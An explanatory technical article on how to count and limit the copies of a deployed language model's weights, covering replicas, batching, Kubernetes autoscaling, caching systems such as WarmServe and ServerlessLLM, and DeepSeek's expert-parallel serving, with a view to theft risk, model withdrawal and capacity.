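# Counting and limiting the copies of a deployed AI model

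## What counts as a copy of an AI model, and why does the number matter?

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is in practice a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which then hold nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Weights sit in ordinary computer files, which people can copy like any others. A company that serves a popular model to the public has many sets of the same weights at once, some in storage and others loaded on machines in several data centres. The number of copies depends on the definition of a copy, and the possible answers can differ by a factor of a thousand.

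Large models run on accelerators, which are chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do many multiplications in parallel and have their own fast memory. A server with several accelerators, commonly eight, is called a node. A hypothetical model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each has 400 gigabytes of files. That is too much for one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, but it fits in the 640 gigabytes of a node with eight of them if the software gives each accelerator one part of the weights, called a shard. The files take more than five minutes to arrive over a network connection of 10 gigabits a second, so operators often also keep a set of them in nearby storage, called a cache, such as the node's own disk.

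A replica is a serving unit that works independently of the others, with the model's weights in accelerator memory and software taking requests. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling, describes a large service as a front-end scheduler that sends each request to one of a collection of GPU instances, each running one replica. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) classifies serving software by whether it manages one replica or several.

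### The four counts

Suppose the operator of the imaginary model keeps its files in three regions (separate data-centre locations) and runs 40 replicas, each on its own node. Each replica is handling 100 conversations.

| Count | In the example | What adds one |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | 3 | Someone saves another complete set of files |
| Loaded copies | 40 | A machine reads a complete set into accelerator memory |
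| Replicas | 40 | Another serving unit starts to take requests |
| Conversations or agents | 4,000 | A user or a program starts another task |

The jump from 40 to 4,000 comes from batching. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the accelerators must read the weights again for each token. Serving one request at a time therefore wastes the accelerators, since a pass over the entire model yields a single token (*GAUSS*, 2026). Serving software avoids this by processing many requests together, so that the accelerators read the weights once per step for the whole batch. Under continuous batching, now the usual method, requests can join or leave between steps (*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, 2026). If each of the eight accelerators in the example reads 3 terabytes a second, together they can read the 400 gigabytes of weights about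 60 times a second. That would give a single conversation 60 tokens a second, or a hundred batched conversations nearly 6,000 in total, from the same set of weights.

Each conversation has its own KV ("key-value") cache, which holds the intermediate results that the model keeps for the text so far. It contains no weights and is unrelated to the caches that hold model files. *SLIM* (2026) identifies the accelerator memory it takes up as the eventual limit on batch size, since every active request has a KV cache that grows as the text gets longer. *Vesta* reports that a single request of 64,000 tokens fills 10 gigabytes on one model, Hy3. If the imaginary model needed as much memory per token, the 240 gigabytes left on its node would hold 24 such requests, or about 770 conversations of 2,000 tokens. Operators can also set a lower limit. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with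 SLA Guarantees* (2025) describes a setting in common serving engines that caps the number of concurrent requests. The number of conversations per copy is therefore not fixed.

The example has 40 loaded copies and 40 replicas. These two counts often match, but they can differ. A node that has loaded the model but isn't taking requests yet holds a loaded copy but isn't a working replica. Some operators also divide the work, with one group of accelerators reading the user's text and another writing the reply. Both groups need the whole model, so an operator who counts the pair as one replica has two loaded copies for that replica. The stored count is the least stable of the four in practice, because it rises from three to 43 if each of the 40 nodes keeps the files on its own disk.

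The last row is a little more complicated for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent doesn't have its own copy of the weights. Each step is a separate request, so the scheduler may send successive steps to different replicas, and an agent that is waiting for a test program to finish takes up no place in any batch.

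### What published numbers of copies count

Most of the large numbers people cite are counts of parallel workers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of its model GPT-4 in parallel. He assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second, and that the same hardware would be free to run the model afterwards. At roughly 10¹² operations per token, that hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second. He divided this by ten tokens a second for each "copy", a generous guess at how fast one person writes, speaks and thinks, to get 300,000.

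That calculation does not use the number of loaded copies. If each replica put out 6,000 tokens a second, as in the example above, 500 loaded copies would do the work of Davidson's 300,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was more explicit about the unit in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) of "millions of instances". Those instances can hardly be loaded copies either, because a million separate copies of even the imaginary 400-gigabyte model would occupy eight million accelerators.

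Because the unit is a notional worker, the total moves with the definition of a worker. Usage figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, doubled to allow for later growth, imply that ChatGPT was producing about 9 million tokens a second in 2024. At Davidson's pace, this time read as ten words a second, that is a population of about 675,000. At the speed of an average human typist it is 7.8 million, with the same machines running the same weights. Forecasts scatter far more widely. With the pace per worker fixed at ten words a second, calculations for 2030 give

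- about 8,000 workers, if the computation per token grows in proportion to the computation spent on training;
- about 20 million, from projected numbers and speeds of chips;
- about 6 billion, if the computation per token stays where it was for GPT-4.

All of these estimates assume that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human work. If the model needs a thousand tokens where a person needs one, each figure shrinks by a factor of a thousand. It is reasonable to attempt rough estimates of how much labour AI might supply, but they cannot be used to count how many sets of weights exist.

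Anthropic has since published a figure for agents that are actually running. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report of September 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls it the "most-used internal platform", which makes it clearer that there are others.

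This is a count of agents, the last row of the table, on one platform, and it excludes customers' conversations. At 100 agents to a replica, 300 loaded copies would be enough for all 30,000; at 770 to a replica, about 39 would. Agents are still a sensible thing to count for oversight, because the burden on a monitoring system depends on what the agents do. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from this platform, each of the 30,000 agents made one roughly every 80 seconds on average.

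A second measure from the same company is even further from a count of copies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Because agents can run at night, this ratio can correspond to fewer than six agents running at once per employee. For someone who works 40 hours a week, it means 240 agent hours, which average 1.4 agents at any moment if spread over all 168 hours of the week.

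### Three reasons to count

Theft is the most obvious reason the number matters. Someone could take the weights from any place where a copy is stored or loaded, so the relevant count is stored plus loaded copies, which is 43 in the example, or 83 if every node also caches the files. Conversations don't add to the count, because users receive text and no weights. (A rival can train a second model to imitate the answers, but that model has different weights.) If each place had an independent 0.1% chance a year of losing its copy, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁴³, about 4%, or about 8% with 83 places. Independence is a poor assumption, however. The 40 nodes probably run the same software under the same administrators, so an intruder who gets into one may well get into all of them, while a forgotten backup under a different password is a separate risk. The total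 can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and a security team would want to know how many differently guarded places there are.

Estimates like Davidson's use the developer's own hardware as the limit on how much a model can be run. A single theft of the weights removes that limit, because the thieves, and anyone they pass the files to, can run the model on whatever machines they can get.

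An operator may also have to withdraw a model, for example because testers find that it gives dangerous help or because a newer version replaces it. The operator then has to remove every stored copy and every loaded one. Deleting the three sets of files would leave 40 replicas running, since a model already in accelerator memory no longer needs its files. If the operator only stopped the replicas, the serving software, which starts and stops replicas as demand changes, could load the model again from the files. For a withdrawal, the operator needs a list of the copies and their locations more than a total, and any duty to account for copies would depend on such a list. The total is still useful as a check, because if the records show 83 copies and the operator has confirmed the removal of 82, one is unaccounted for.

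The third reason is capacity. The number of copies loaded in working replicas limits how much work a model can do at once. Forty replicas at 6,000 tokens a second each produce at most 240,000 tokens a second, which is equivalent to 24,000 workers at Davidson's figure of ten tokens a second per worker. A fourth set of files stored in a fourth region would not raise that limit. People who worry about very large numbers of AI agents acting together have good reason to care about the limit, but it depends on the output of each copy as well as the number of copies. Faster accelerators or a better batching method would raise it without adding copies. Useful work may also stop growing well before the limit is reached. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their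 agents produced.

### Borderline cases

Some cases are borderline, and how to count them depends on which of these purposes the count is for.

A single shard is clearly not a copy, because it cannot run as a model on its own. The eight shards on a node together make up one loaded copy, so counting accelerators in the example would give 320 copies instead of 40. The distinction offers little protection against theft, since a thief who can read one accelerator's memory can probably read the memory of the other seven on the node.

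Partial duplication is harder to count. A language model consists of layers that process data one after another, and *CoCoScale* (2026) describes a system that duplicates only some of them on other devices. When a batch of 15 requests reaches the duplicated layers, for example, the system sends 7 to one set and 8 to the other, then gathers the results and continues. This increases capacity without creating a second complete set of weights, so the number of loaded copies is unchanged under the strict definition. An operator who cares about capacity would have to record the extra layers separately, and anyone withdrawing the model would have to clear them too.

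Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen shrinks the imaginary model from 400 gigabytes to about 100, which fits on two accelerators, so the node that held one replica could now hold four. The answers usually get somewhat worse. Almost every stored number changes, so a search for files identical to the original won't find the quantised version. It still makes sense to count it as a copy, whether the concern is theft, withdrawal or capacity, because it can do most of what the original can.

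Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) produces a derivative of the same size, with somewhat different weights and perhaps different behaviour. The derivative is often as useful to a thief as the original. Whether an operator withdrawing the original should also withdraw the derivative depends on the reason for the withdrawal. Dangerous knowledge in the original has very likely survived in the derivative, but fine-tuning may have removed a bad habit of phrasing. The operator can make this decision only if the records show which model the derivative came from.

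An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how a base model behaves. In the common low-rank design, the adapter leaves a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights (about 67 million numbers) unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. These two tables contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original. An adapter is not a copy, because a thief who takes only the adapter cannot run anything without the base model. One loaded base model can serve a hundred adapters, so customers may see a hundred different models when only one copy is loaded. Removing the base model disables all of them. If a developer instead adds the adapter's numbers into the base weights and saves the result, the new 400-gigabyte file is a complete derivative and belongs on the list of stored copies.

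## How does a serving system decide how many copies to run?

The imaginary operator in the previous section ran 40 replicas. Operators usually base such a number on a forecast of demand, and software then adjusts it while the service runs. For a model that fits on one node, the calculation is simple, and the main judgement is how much spare capacity to keep. The calculation is harder when several models need the same accelerators. Operators spread very large models over many nodes, which can make it unclear what counts as one replica.

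### From demand to replicas

The basic formula is

R = ceil(q / (u × c))

where R is the number of replicas, q is the peak demand, c is the most that one replica can deliver, u is the share of that capacity the operator plans to use (the target utilisation), and "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose users want 50,000 tokens a second at the busiest time of day and one replica delivers 2,000. (The earlier figure of nearly 6,000 followed from memory speed alone. A working replica also spends time reading users' prompts, and its batches are often less than full.) At 70% utilisation the operator counts on 1,400 tokens a second from each replica. Since 50,000 / 1,400 = 35.7, it needs 36 replicas.

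The operator plans for less than 100% utilisation because requests arrive irregularly, and a replica with no slack builds up a queue that it can't clear. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a request takes on average 1 / (1 − u) times as long as the work itself, or 3.3 times as long at 70% utilisation and 10 times at 90%. A replica that batches requests doesn't follow this model exactly, but its delays also climb steeply near full load. The value of c also depends on the batch size the operator chooses. Larger batches raise c but make each user wait longer for the next token, so an operator that promises faster answers needs more replicas for the same demand.

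If the three regions receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the demand, the operator has to round up the number of replicas in each region. It also adds one spare replica per region in case a node fails.

| Region | Peak demand (tokens a second) | Demand / 1,400 | Rounded up | With one spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25,000 | 17.9 | 18 | 19 |
| Second | 15,000 | 10.7 | 11 | 12 |
| Third | 10,000 | 7.1 | 8 | 9 |
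| Total | 50,000 | 35.7 | 37 | 40 |

The spares cover the loss of one node in each region, but not the loss of a whole region. Without the first region, the other 21 replicas could deliver at most 42,000 tokens a second, which is less than the peak. To meet peak demand during such an outage, an operator has to run considerably more than 40 replicas.

The peak q is itself a forecast. Lou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WarmServe*, a paper on serving several models from the same GPUs, use a simple method. For each five-minute window they average the peaks in the same window on the previous seven days, then add a correction for how far the latest ten windows departed from their own averages. Take a correction with only three windows, where the load exceeded its average by 40, 20 and 10 requests, latest first. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give (160 + 40 + 10) / 7 = 30, so a usual peak of 100 concurrent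 requests becomes a forecast of 130. (The formula as printed gives the oldest window the largest weight, while the text says that recent errors count most, so the formula probably contains a slip.)

On AzureConv, a record of real chat requests, the method's forecasts of the peaks were off by 7.3% on average. If the imaginary operator's peak were higher than forecast by that much, it would reach 53,650 tokens a second and require 39 replicas, still within the 40. Sudden bursts are a bigger problem, because this kind of forecast predicts the daily pattern and little else. The same paper cites a production service where requests rose fivefold within two seconds.

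### The control loop

The control plane is the software that keeps the chosen number of replicas running. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source example, starts and stops software in units called Pods. Each Pod runs on a single node, so one Pod is one replica here. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Deployments*, the operator describes a desired state and a controller changes the actual state to match it at a controlled rate. If the desired state is 40 replicas and a node failure leaves 39, the controller starts another. It also replaces a replica that an administrator stops by hand, so anyone who wants fewer replicas has to change the desired number.

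Autoscaling changes that number automatically. By default, the loop in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* runs every 15 seconds and applies this formula:

desired replicas = ceil(current replicas × current metric / desired metric)

The metric is whatever measure of load the operator picks, averaged over the replicas. If the metric is tokens per second per replica, its current value is q / R and its desired value is u × c, here 1,400. Multiplying R by the ratio of the current value to the desired value gives q / (u × c). This is the same as the planning formula, except that q is now current demand instead of a forecast peak.

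At peak, the first region's 19 replicas each handle about 1,316 tokens a second. That is 6% below the desired value, and Kubernetes by default ignores deviations of up to 10%, so all 19 stay. The second region's 12 replicas each handle 1,250, which is 11% below, so the autoscaler cuts them to 11. It also cuts the third region from nine to eight. The autoscaler therefore removes two of the three spares when they are most useful, unless the operator has set a minimum number of replicas for each region.

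A metric based on tokens produced also makes scaling slow during a burst. Suppose demand in the first region jumps fivefold to 125,000 tokens a second, which calls for 90 replicas. The 19 existing replicas can't produce more than 2,000 tokens a second each, however long the queue gets, so the metric stops at 2,000 and the formula gives only 28. Kubernetes treats replicas that report no figures yet as idle when it considers scaling up, so it adds no more until the new ones have loaded. The next rounds bring the number to 40, 58 and then 83, where scaling stops because the remaining gap is within the 10% tolerance. Each round takes more than five minutes if the nodes fetch the weights over the network, so reaching 83 takes more than 20. A metric that includes waiting requests avoids this because it keeps rising with demand. The default rules would then let the number of replicas double every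 15 seconds, although loading would still take minutes and the region would need enough free nodes.

Kubernetes is designed to scale down more slowly than it scales up. It uses the highest replica count recommended in the last five minutes, so that a short lull doesn't remove replicas that would soon have to be loaded again. The number of replicas tends to lag behind rising demand because loading takes time, and behind falling demand because of this rule.

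### Updates add copies for a while

When the operator replaces a model with a new version, old and new replicas run side by side. By default, Kubernetes does a rolling update, which starts new replicas and stops old ones in steps. Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* gives two default limits: extra replicas (the surge) and unavailable replicas may each be up to 25% of the desired number. With 40 desired replicas, the total can rise to 50 and the number available can fall to 30. Kubernetes rounds the surge up for each Deployment (the object that holds the desired state), so if three regions have their own Deployments of 19, 12 and 9 replicas, the limits are 24, 15 and 12, for a total of 51.

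More than 50 copies can still be loaded at once, because Kubernetes' total excludes replicas that are shutting down, which may still be finishing their last answers with their weights in memory. For example, 30 old replicas could be serving while 20 new ones load and another ten old ones shut down. Kubernetes would report 50 replicas, but they would occupy 60 nodes. *KEP-3973*, a proposal for changing Kubernetes, explains that replicas can stay in this state for a considerable time, whether an update or something else removes them. The proposal adds a separate count of terminating replicas, now on by default, and leaves the old total unchanged so that programs that read it don't break. Operators have to add the two counts to get the full number.

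Keeping ten spare nodes for occasional updates is expensive. The operator can instead set the surge to zero and replace replicas in place, which leaves as few as 30 working during the update. Those 30 could still carry the peak of 50,000 tokens a second, but at 83% utilisation instead of 70%, so it would be better to update during a quiet hour.

### Where to put the replicas

The formula doesn't determine which machines the replicas should run on. A replica needs free accelerator memory and should be near its users, and loading the weights takes time on a machine that doesn't have them yet.

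Distance matters least of the three for a chatbot. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a region 6,000 kilometres away adds at least 0.06 seconds. Starting a replica from nothing (a cold start) takes tens of seconds to minutes, according to *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of serving systems by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026). During a burst of requests, using a spare replica on another continent is therefore usually better than waiting for a new one nearby, unless a law or contract requires the data to stay in the region.

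An operator can avoid cold starts, the delays while a model loads, by keeping idle replicas of every model ready, but those replicas take up memory on accelerators that could be doing other work. The problem grows with the number of models, and Lou and colleagues note that OpenAI offers more than 20 variants through its API. Their system, WarmServe, loads the weights of several models onto the same idle GPUs in advance, a technique they call prewarming. When one of these models gets a burst of requests, the system gives it the GPUs and discards the other models' weights.

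In the WarmServe paper's tests, a model with 70 billion weights took 40.3 seconds to produce its first token when its weights were in the server's main memory. It took 0.67 seconds when the weights were already on the GPUs, and 0.05 seconds when a replica was already running. Moving the weights explains little of the difference, because the model's 128 gigabytes, split over four GPUs, could be transferred from main memory in about half a second at the connection's nominal speed. Most of the 40 seconds must go to other steps, such as loading software libraries and setting up communication between the GPUs, which WarmServe also does in advance. An operator could probably get much of the benefit by doing those steps in advance, without holding additional copies of the weights on its GPUs.

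WarmServe has to choose which models to prewarm and where. It calculates how many replicas each model will need for its forecast average load and calls the missing ones basic. Any further replicas it would need for the forecast peak are burst replicas. Each candidate gets a score. For a model that takes T seconds to load and lacks N replicas in total, the scores are

- basic: exp(−i / N) × T
- burst: exp(−j / N) × T × (peak load − average load) / average load

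where i counts the basic replicas from zero and j continues the count through the burst replicas. The exponential makes each additional replica of a model worth less than the one before. The factor T favours models that would keep users waiting longest, and the last factor favours models that expect a sharp peak.

For example, two models might each have replicas that handle 32 requests at once. Model A needs four GPUs and takes 40 seconds to load. It has two replicas running, and its expected load is 100 concurrent requests on average and 125 at peak. Both loads require four replicas, so A lacks two basic replicas, which score 40 and 24.3. Model B needs one GPU and takes 25 seconds to load. It has one replica running, and its expected load is 20 requests on average but 90 at peak, so it lacks two burst replicas. Its load more than quadruples at peak, and the missing replicas score 87.5 and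 53.1. WarmServe still deals with A's replicas first, because basic replicas always come before burst replicas, whatever their scores.

The placement algorithm is greedy, meaning that it places one replica at a time and doesn't revise earlier choices in the same round. All GPUs of a replica must be in the same server. The GPUs of two prewarmed replicas must either be completely separate, or one set must lie wholly inside the other. Among the groups of GPUs that satisfy these rules and have enough memory, WarmServe prefers those where the new replica would have the highest score, and picks the one whose existing replicas have the lowest total. If there is no such group, it picks the lowest total among all of them. On a server with eight idle GPUs, the example goes as follows:

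1. A's first replica goes on GPUs 1 to 4, which are empty.
2. A's second replica goes on GPUs 5 to 8, because its score of 24.3 is lower than the 40 already on the first four.
3. B's first replica outscores both of A's, so any GPU is acceptable. It goes on GPU 5, where the replica it might displace is the less valuable one.
4. B's second replica has a lower score than the replica of B on GPU 5, so it goes on GPU 6.

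This placement helps when B's burst arrives. B takes over GPU 5, and A's second copy becomes unusable because it has lost one of its four shards. When B then takes GPU 6 as well, no other copy is lost, and A's first copy is still intact on GPUs 1 to 4. If B's second replica had been on GPU 1, the burst would have made both copies of A unusable.

Before the burst, those eight GPUs hold four loaded copies but no working replicas. WarmServe also loads weights onto GPUs that are still serving another model but will soon be free, using part of the memory set aside for KV caches. If a GPU has 40 gigabytes for KV caches and a limit of 32 requests, and only eight requests remain, the system reserves at least a quarter of that space for them. That leaves up to 30 gigabytes, which can hold two models of 12.5 gigabytes each. When the old replica stops, its weights can also stay in memory, so the number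 of replicas falls but the number of loaded copies doesn't. An operator using such a system can't count the loaded copies by checking which models its GPUs are serving.

The evidence for prewarming is good but comes from small models on little hardware. Lou and colleagues tested their prewarming system, WarmServe, on 16 GPUs with models from 2023. It shortened the longest waits (the delay that 1% of requests exceed) by a factor of 1.5 to 51, depending on the load, compared with a system that only leaves stopped models in GPU memory. When the researchers replaced their placement algorithm with simple rotation through the GPUs, the share of requests answered within a tenth of a second fell to 29% of its previous level. Without any prewarming, it fell to 15% of that level.

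A simulation with 512 GPUs compared prewarming with starting replicas early on the same forecasts. At 320 requests a second, the delay was 0.18 seconds for both. At 800 requests a second, it was 0.38 seconds with prewarming and 4.42 without. Sharing idle GPUs is therefore mainly useful when a cluster is busy. It also requires models small enough to fit together. The imaginary 400-gigabyte model fills most of a node, so a second model of that size wouldn't fit beside it.

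### A model spread over 144 GPUs

The replicas described so far each occupy a few GPUs or one node, and counting them is straightforward. In early 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an overview of how it served its models V3 and R1. There are several defensible answers to how many copies that design runs.

Both models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called routed experts, and each of these layers uses only eight of them for any one token. The remaining weights, including those of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, process every token. Volcengine's *深度解析:通过 AIBrix 多节点部署 DeepSeek-R1 671B 模型*, a deployment guide from a Chinese cloud provider, lists R1 as having 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The deployment it describes uses two nodes, each with eight 80-gigabyte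 GPUs. At one byte per weight, the weights would take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on one node.

DeepSeek used many more GPUs per copy. Like the operators mentioned earlier, it used separate accelerators for reading the user's text (prefill) and writing the reply (decoding). Noor and colleagues explain that computing speed limits prefill, while decoding depends on how fast the GPUs can read their memory. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's overview, and Mishra's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the same sizes for the prefill and decoding units.

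| | Prefill unit | Decoding unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4 | 18 |
| GPUs | 32 | 144 |
| Routed experts on each GPU, per layer | 9 | 2 |
| Slots for the 256 routed experts | 288 | 288 |
| Copies of the attention weights | 32 | 144 |

Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* summarises the company's reasons for spreading the experts so widely. Each GPU reads only a few experts from memory, which reduces delay, and the batches can be larger. The larger batches make a substantial difference. If a batch contains 100 tokens and each token uses eight of 256 experts, an expert receives about three tokens on average, so the GPU reads a lot of weights for little computation. If 144 GPUs contribute 100 tokens each, every expert receives about 450.

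There are 32 more slots than experts because some experts get more tokens than others, and a busy one would delay the rest. DeepSeek's software puts second copies of busy experts in the extra slots. It decides how many copies to run for each expert separately, much as a serving system does for a whole model.

A decoding unit contains only one complete set of weights. At least 224 of the 256 experts in each layer have only one slot, so the unit can't assemble a second set. Counting the attention weights would give 144 copies, but these aren't replicas because they can't work independently. vLLM-Ascend's *多节点分布式处理(DeepSeek)*, documentation for running such models on Huawei's accelerators, describes the same arrangement of copied attention layers and divided experts. All devices have to pass through the expert layers in step, so a device with no requests performs empty calculations to keep up.

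Counting by the volume of weights gives a third answer, about 4.6 copies. If E is the number of weights in the routed experts and X is the number in everything else, both in billions, then X + E = 671 and X + (8/256) × E = 37, so E is about 654 and X about 17. If every GPU holds all the weights outside the routed experts, the decoding unit stores about 2.4 trillion weights in its 144 copies of them and 0.7 trillion in its 288 expert slots. The total is 3.1 trillion, about 4.6 times the size of the model. At one byte per weight, this is roughly 22 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 42 in the two-node arrangement, which leaves more memory for KV caches.

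The right count depends on its purpose. For capacity, a decoding unit counts as one unit, but it needs a prefill unit to work with, so a working pair contains two loaded copies. For theft, spreading the model across nodes offers some protection that the single-node model lacked. Each GPU holds two experts, so an intruder would have to read the memory of at least 128 GPUs, or 16 nodes, to get all 256 experts from a decoding unit. The intruder would probably look for the stored files instead.

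The total for the whole service is just as uncertain. Pandaily and Atlas Cloud both report that V3 and R1 together occupied a peak of 278 nodes and an average of 226.75 in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. If all 278 nodes belonged to complete units, with at least one of each kind, eight combinations were possible, ranging from 17 units (15 decoding and two prefill) to 66 (one decoding and 65 prefill). Since V3 and R1 have different weights, each needed units of both kinds, which lowers the maximum to 59. The same nodes could have held 139 two-node replicas like Volcengine's. The number of copies also changed during the day, because DeepSeek moved nodes to research and training at night when demand was low.

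Large units also change the result of the planning formula. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) reports 14,800 output tokens a second per node, so a decoding unit of 18 nodes produces about 266,000. The imaginary operator's total demand of 50,000 would use only 19% of one unit's capacity. Serving three regions would take three decoding units and three prefill units, or 66 nodes without any spares. The smaller replicas needed only 40, including spares. The design suits a company with a lot of demand in one place.

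Unit size is an engineering choice. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a reproduction of the system on 12 nodes, compared with 22 for DeepSeek's smallest working pair. It reports 22,300 output tokens a second per node, but this is only loosely comparable with DeepSeek's live traffic because the test used a different chip and prompts of a fixed length. The developers of vLLM, an open-source serving program, reached 2,200 tokens a second per GPU, or 17,600 per node, on a newer chip in late 2025. Improvements like these increase c in the formula, so an operator can serve the same demand with fewer copies.

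SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind also separate the two stages and spread experts widely in production. If so, a count of the copies one of these companies runs is hard to interpret without knowing the size and type of its serving units.

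## Where do copies come from that nobody ordered?

The control plane holds the number of replicas at a set value, but no comparable setting controls the number of complete copies of the weights. Each time the weights are loaded, they pass through several kinds of storage, most of which keep a copy to make the next load faster. An operator that orders 40 replicas can end up with more than a hundred complete copies of the weights.

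### One load, from the store to the accelerator

Suppose the operator of the imaginary 400-gigabyte model keeps the original files in object storage (a cloud service for large files) in its first region. A node in the second region has to start a replica.

1. The second region's store copies the files from the first, so that its nodes don't each have to fetch them over a long distance. Both regions then have a copy, which lasts until someone deletes it by hand or an expiry rule does.
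2. The node downloads the files to its own disk. They stay there until the disk is full and another model needs the space.
3. The node reads the files into main memory, the server's ordinary memory, which is much faster than the disk. This copy stays until another model displaces it, a time limit runs out or the machine restarts.
4. The node sends the weights from main memory to the accelerators, one shard to each. They disappear when the replica stops, unless the system keeps them for a quick restart, as WarmServe does.

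*ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses most of this path. It is meant for "serverless" hosting, where customers upload models and pay only for what they use, and the provider loads a model when requests for it arrive.

To make room for another model in its cache, ServerlessLLM evicts, or removes, the least recently used one. If main memory has room for three models, and requests arrive for A, A, A, B, C and then D, this rule evicts A, because its last request is the oldest. A rule that evicts the least frequently used model would keep A and evict B or C. A cache can also remove models after a time limit. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ServerlessLLM for *BLITZSCALE*, a paper on a competing system, they set a limit of five minutes in main memory.

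Which of these rules a server follows matters a great deal to anyone who wants a copy gone. With a five-minute limit, copies in main memory disappear within five minutes of the last request. The other two rules set no time limit, because they remove a model only when something else needs the space. Fu and colleagues note that a server with eight GPUs can have up to 64 terabytes of fast disk, enough for 160 models of 400 gigabytes. An operator with 20 models of that size would fill an eighth of that disk, so the server would never need to delete one to make room.

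### Forty replicas and 143 sets of weights

After a few busy weeks, the imaginary operator's service might look like this:

| Place | Complete sets | Time to load a replica from there |
|---|---|---|
| Regional stores | 3 | 320 seconds |
| Node disks | 60 | 7 seconds |
| Main memory | 40 | 0.8 seconds |
| Accelerators | 40 | already loaded |
| Total | 143 | |

The 60 disks belong to the 40 nodes that run replicas now and 20 that ran one earlier, for example on a busier day. Main memory serves as a cache here, so the total is 40 loaded copies and 103 stored ones. Together they take up 57 terabytes.

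Starting a replica adds more sets than stopping one removes. A new replica adds three sets (on disk, in main memory and on the accelerators) if its node has never run the model, and two if the files are already on the disk. Stopping a replica removes only the set on the accelerators. If the autoscaler halves the number of replicas at night, the number of sets drops only from 143 to 123, and it may stay there until other models need the space.

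Some of these sets would be hard to recognise. ServerlessLLM converts uploaded files into a format that loads faster, with the weights grouped by the GPU they will go to. A search for files identical to the originals would miss the converted files, even though the weights are the same, and would also miss quantised versions. The system also manages main memory in small chunks, so if it evicts only some of a model's chunks, the set left in memory is incomplete.

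### What the extra copies are for

Engineers keep the extra copies to shorten cold starts. The times in the table assume a network speed of 10 gigabits a second and the nominal speeds that Fu and colleagues give for an eight-GPU server, which are 60 gigabytes a second from disk and 512 gigabytes a second from main memory. Real loads can take much longer. With the standard software PyTorch, loading a model with 70 billion weights onto eight GPUs took 84 seconds even when the files were already on the server's disk. A user whose request triggers such a load must wait for it to finish, after which the model needs less than a tenth of a second per token.

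Keeping copies of a model nearby explains only part of ServerlessLLM's speed. In tests on four servers, a model with 6.7 billion weights took 12.1 seconds to start with Ray Serve, an existing serving system, 8.2 seconds with Ray Serve and a disk cache, and 0.8 seconds with ServerlessLLM. Much of the gain therefore came from reading the files more efficiently and from sending requests to servers that already had the model. With a model of 30 billion weights, ServerlessLLM answered 89% of requests within five minutes, compared with 26% for Ray Serve with the cache.

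ServerlessLLM also spreads copies through the way it chooses a server. The system estimates the start-up time on each server as q + n/b, where q is the wait for loads already in the queue, n is the size of the model and b is the speed of the slowest link the weights must cross. Suppose server A has a 400-gigabyte model in main memory, which it can load at 512 gigabytes per second, but other loads will keep it busy for 12 seconds. Its estimate is 12 + 400/512 = 12.8 seconds. Server B has the model only on disk, which it can load at 60 gigabytes per second, but has no queue, so its estimate is 400/60 = 6.7 seconds. The system picks B, which then also has the weights in main memory, and A keeps its copy.

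ServerlessLLM can move a running conversation to another server, which frees the first server for a different model whose weights are already stored there. The new server loads the conversation's model and catches up with the conversation before the old server stops running it, so one replica briefly has two loaded copies. In one test, the system made 114 such moves while handling 513 requests.

### Designs that need fewer copies

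A cache in main memory is less useful when many models share it. *λScale* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a node with twelve models on disk and room for three in main memory. Each model received one request a minute, and the node evicted the least recently used model. Over 95% of the models that entered main memory were evicted within 15 seconds, because a request arrived every five seconds on average and three requests for other models were enough to push one out. The paper also replayed two 12-hour records of real traffic with a time limit of 15 seconds. The weights had to be read from disk in 64% of starts in one record and 36% of starts in the other.

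Their system, λScale, gets the weights from other nodes instead. It divides the model into blocks, and each node passes on the blocks it has received while more are arriving. Sending b blocks from one node until N nodes have them all takes

b + ceil(log₂ N) − 1

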